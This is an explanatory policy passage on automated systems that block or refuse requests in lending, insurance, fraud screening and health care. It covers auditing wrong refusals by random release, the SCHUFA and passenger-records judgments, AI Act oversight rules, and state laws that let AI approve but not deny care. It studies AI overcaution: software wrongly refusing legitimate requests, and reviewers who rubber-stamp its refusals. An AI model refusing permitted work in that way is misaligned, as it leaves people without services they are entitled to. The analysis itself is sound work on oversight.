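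These are upper limits, and the fall in approvals does not prove that the blocker is steering anything, because the proposals may have got worse. Staff can check by resubmitting a fixed set of old proposals every month and after every update to the model. If the blocker still approves 95 percent of the set, the proposals have changed, but if it now approves 60 percent, the blocker has changed. The set has to stay out of the model's training data, or the model may learn the expected answers.

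The figures also vary by chance. If the true approval rate is 95 percent, a random sample of 400 submissions will usually show a rate between 93 and 97 percent. A drop to 90 percent therefore deserves investigation, but a drop to 94 percent does not.

Changes in what people propose are the hardest to measure, because nobody records the requests that people decide not to make. An institution can introduce a blocker in some offices before others and compare their requests. The *JAMA* study of WISeR used a similar comparison between states and found a fall in treatment that counting refusals could not have revealed. This comparison is no longer possible once every office has the blocker, so the institution has to plan it before launch.

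### Releasing blocked cases at random

Institutions usually learn much more about a blocker's wrong approvals than about its wrong refusals. A lender loses money when it approves a bad loan, but it never finds out when it turns down someone who would have repaid. Appeals reveal some wrong refusals, but the people who appeal are not typical of everyone eligible to do so.

A lender can fairly estimate how many of its software's blocks are wrong by approving a random sample of the blocked applications. Suppose the software blocks 10,000 applications a year, the lender approves 200 of them at random, and 60 of those borrowers repay. Then about 30 percent of the blocks were wrong, or 3,000 a year, with a likely range of 2,400 to 3,600. An estimate based on appeals would be far off. If 100 of the rejected applicants had appealed and 80 had won, the lender might have concluded either that 80 percent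 of the refusals were wrong or that only 80 of the 10,000 were.

The lender can reduce its losses by releasing the riskiest cases less often. Each released case then counts as 1/*p* blocked cases in the estimate, where *p* is its probability of release. Suppose the lender releases 2 percent of 9,000 borderline cases and 90 of those 180 turn out well. Those 90 represent an estimated 4,500 wrong refusals. If the lender also releases 0.5 percent of the 1,000 worst cases and one of those five turns out well, that case represents another 200 wrong refusals. The estimate for the worst cases is very rough because it depends on five people.

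Michael Manapat, then at the payments company Stripe, described this method in a 2015 talk. Stripe let through a small random share of the card payments that its fraud model would have blocked, releasing the most suspicious ones least often. So random release has worked in a business where a single mistake costs a limited amount of money.

Each case should enter the draw only once. If every submission entered, someone who submitted the same fraudulent payment 50 times, with a 2 percent chance each time, would have a 64 percent chance of getting it through.

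Institutions cannot release blocked cases at random when a single mistake could kill someone or break the law. A hospital cannot release a dangerous prescription to see what happens, and a bank cannot knowingly pay a sanctioned company. They can instead ask experts to judge a random mix of blocked and approved cases without showing them the software's decisions. This shows how often the experts disagree with the software, but not who was right.

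### When a score is already a decision

An institution may not adopt any of these designs voluntarily, so the law matters too. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by describing its software's output as advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that much harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

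A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind that information. The agency told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The court held that the score was itself a decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it and a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. It wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

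The court considered real rather than formal authority. It relied on the fact that a low score nearly always stopped the loan, which amounts to a veto, whatever happened to applicants with high scores. A system that can only block can therefore make a decision in the sense of Article 22.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling rests on the German court's finding of fact about how banks treat the scores. The same software could therefore count as making decisions at one bank and only advising at another. A sanctions screen whose reviewers release 999 of every 1,000 alerts would probably not count as making decisions. The court set no percentage, so a lender might approve a few low scorers to make its reliance on the score look weaker.

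When Article 22 applies, it prohibits the automated decision unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March, a draft from the Council, which represents the member governments, appeared to have dropped the change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council announced an agreed position on the wider package on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*),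 so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### The passenger-records judgment

An earlier case concerned software that picks out airline passengers for closer examination. An EU directive requires airlines to send passenger records to national units, which automatically compare them with databases and with preset criteria for terrorism and serious crime. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

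The CJEU noted in its full judgment that human reviewers in 2018 and 2019 had rejected the software's matches for at least five of every six people it identified. The court required a person to check every match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. If the software and the reviewer disagree, the authority must prefer the reviewer's result. Governments must also give reviewers objective criteria, and the units must keep records of the reviews, which makes it possible to check whether reviewers are assessing the matches or just approving them.

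The court barred self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weights of those criteria, without human intervention or review. It reasoned that people may be unable to tell why such a system flagged a passenger. If so, the reviewer could not check the match properly, and the passenger could not challenge it in court.

The judgment's wording may not cover models that engineers freeze and test before each release, because these models do not change themselves, but the reasons for their refusals can be just as hard to find. The judgment interprets one directive and does not bind banks or insurers. Its reasoning still presents a problem for any institution that relies on people to review a machine-learning model's refusals, because a reviewer who cannot find out why a case was blocked can only decide it from scratch or accept the refusal.

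### The AI Act's oversight rules

The EU's AI Act instead permits learned systems in high-risk uses if people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current oversight rule, which requires that the people in charge be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. For a blocker, someone has to decide what that state is, because if a hospital switches off its prescription checker, either every order waits or every order goes through unchecked.

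Article 14 also requires developers to help users stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that it focuses too much on developers, because the bias also comes from the setting in which people work. A developer can display a warning about over-reliance, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer handles each day.

The Act is more concrete about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from cameras. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches and they judge independently, 1 percent will get past both. That figure may be close to 10 percent if the second person can see the first one's answer.

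These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed Article 14 without changing it. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which include credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Banks' screening of payments for sanctions is not on the high-risk list.

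Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A blocker can therefore remain exempt for years, and it is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change. The same regulation moved machinery to the group of products that mainly follow their own sector's law, so Article 14 will not apply directly to a learned interlock on a factory press.

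### Laws that let software approve but not refuse

Some American states have gone further on medical claims by taking the power to refuse away from software.

| State | Statute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | Senate Bill 1120 (2024), Health and Safety Code § 1367.01(k) | AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas | Senate Bill 815 (2025), Insurance Code § 4201.156 | An automated system may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly" |
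| Arizona | House Bill 2175 (2025) | A medical director must review each denial on medical grounds and use independent judgement |
| Maryland | House Bill 820 (2025), Insurance Article § 15-10B-05.1 | AI may not deny, delay or modify health care services |

These laws restrict refusals but leave room for automatic approvals. California's is slightly ambiguous, because it explicitly bans only denying, delaying and modifying care but also says that only a clinician may determine medical necessity. State insurance laws do not govern Medicare or employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, so many Americans get no protection from them.

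The laws let AI approve a request but not refuse one. Suppose a clinician working alone would refuse request *x* with probability h(x), and software approves it first with probability b(x). The chance of a refusal is then (1 − b(x))h(x), which is never more than h(x). An approve-only system therefore cannot make any refusal more likely, just as a veto-only system cannot make any proposal more likely to happen if a block is final.

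Software that can only approve requests can still increase refusals if it changes how clinicians judge the remaining cases. Suppose clinicians alone would refuse 100 of 1,000 requests. The software approves 800, including 20 that clinicians would have refused, and leaves 200 for them. If they judge as before, they refuse 80. But they know that the software approved none of these 200. If this makes them refuse half of the 120 they would otherwise have approved, refusals rise to 140. An insurer could counter this by sending clinicians some requests that the software would have approved, without marking them.

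Whether it is safer to let an AI approve or refuse depends on which mistake does more harm and which is easier to correct. A wrongly approved scan mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrongly refused cancer treatment can kill the patient. The insurer also has a financial reason to limit wrong approvals, so someone is likely to look for them. The states' arrangement suits cases like these, but it is poorly suited to sanctions screening, dangerous prescriptions and weapons, where a wrong approval can be irreversible and the harm may fall on people who had no say.

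Treatments with serious risks are harder to classify. An unnecessary spinal implant harms the patient as well as the insurer, so wrongly approving one automatically may be more dangerous than wrongly refusing it. A state could allow automatic approval only for a list of low-risk services. Lawmakers have so far based these rules on reasoning, without evidence that the rules reduce wrong refusals. Maryland may provide some evidence, because it also requires insurers to report whether they used AI in making adverse decisions.

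### Can human review carry this weight?

All these laws rely on people to correct the software. Ben Green challenged that reliance in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. They can also let agencies and vendors pass the blame to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to submit evidence that an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and to have the public review it before they use the algorithm.

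Newer evidence mostly supports his doubts. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2024) had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people missed most of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught most of them.

The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. But the combination did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI. That fits the cases where human review has worked. Allegheny County's call workers could open records that the tool had misread, and the staff who reviewed airline passengers rejected most of the software's matches. Green is right that a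 signature alone is a weak safeguard, but the evidence does not support giving up on human review where people have information that the software lacks.

Rosenbacke and colleagues are more specific: to exercise control, a person needs information, authority, independence and enough time to change the outcome. Their paper is about people stopping AI systems, but the same conditions apply to people who overrule an AI's refusals. In three cases, one missing condition was enough to weaken the review. The lender in the SCHUFA case had authority but no information about the score. Cigna's doctors, if ProPublica's account is right, had authority but spent almost no time on each claim. WISeR's clinicians lack independence because they work for companies that earn money from refusals.

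They also want institutions to publish the name of the person who answers for each decision, the date the arrangement began, a number that outsiders can check, and a description of a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested under independent observation. They warn that too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the subject, and they say the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures will work.

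Some of this is easy to test. An insurer could submit a few sound requests that its software is known to refuse wrongly, without telling the reviewers, and record how many they release and how long it takes. This would catch reviewers who refuse everything. Banks already run a similar test, using fake violations to catch reviewers who release everything.
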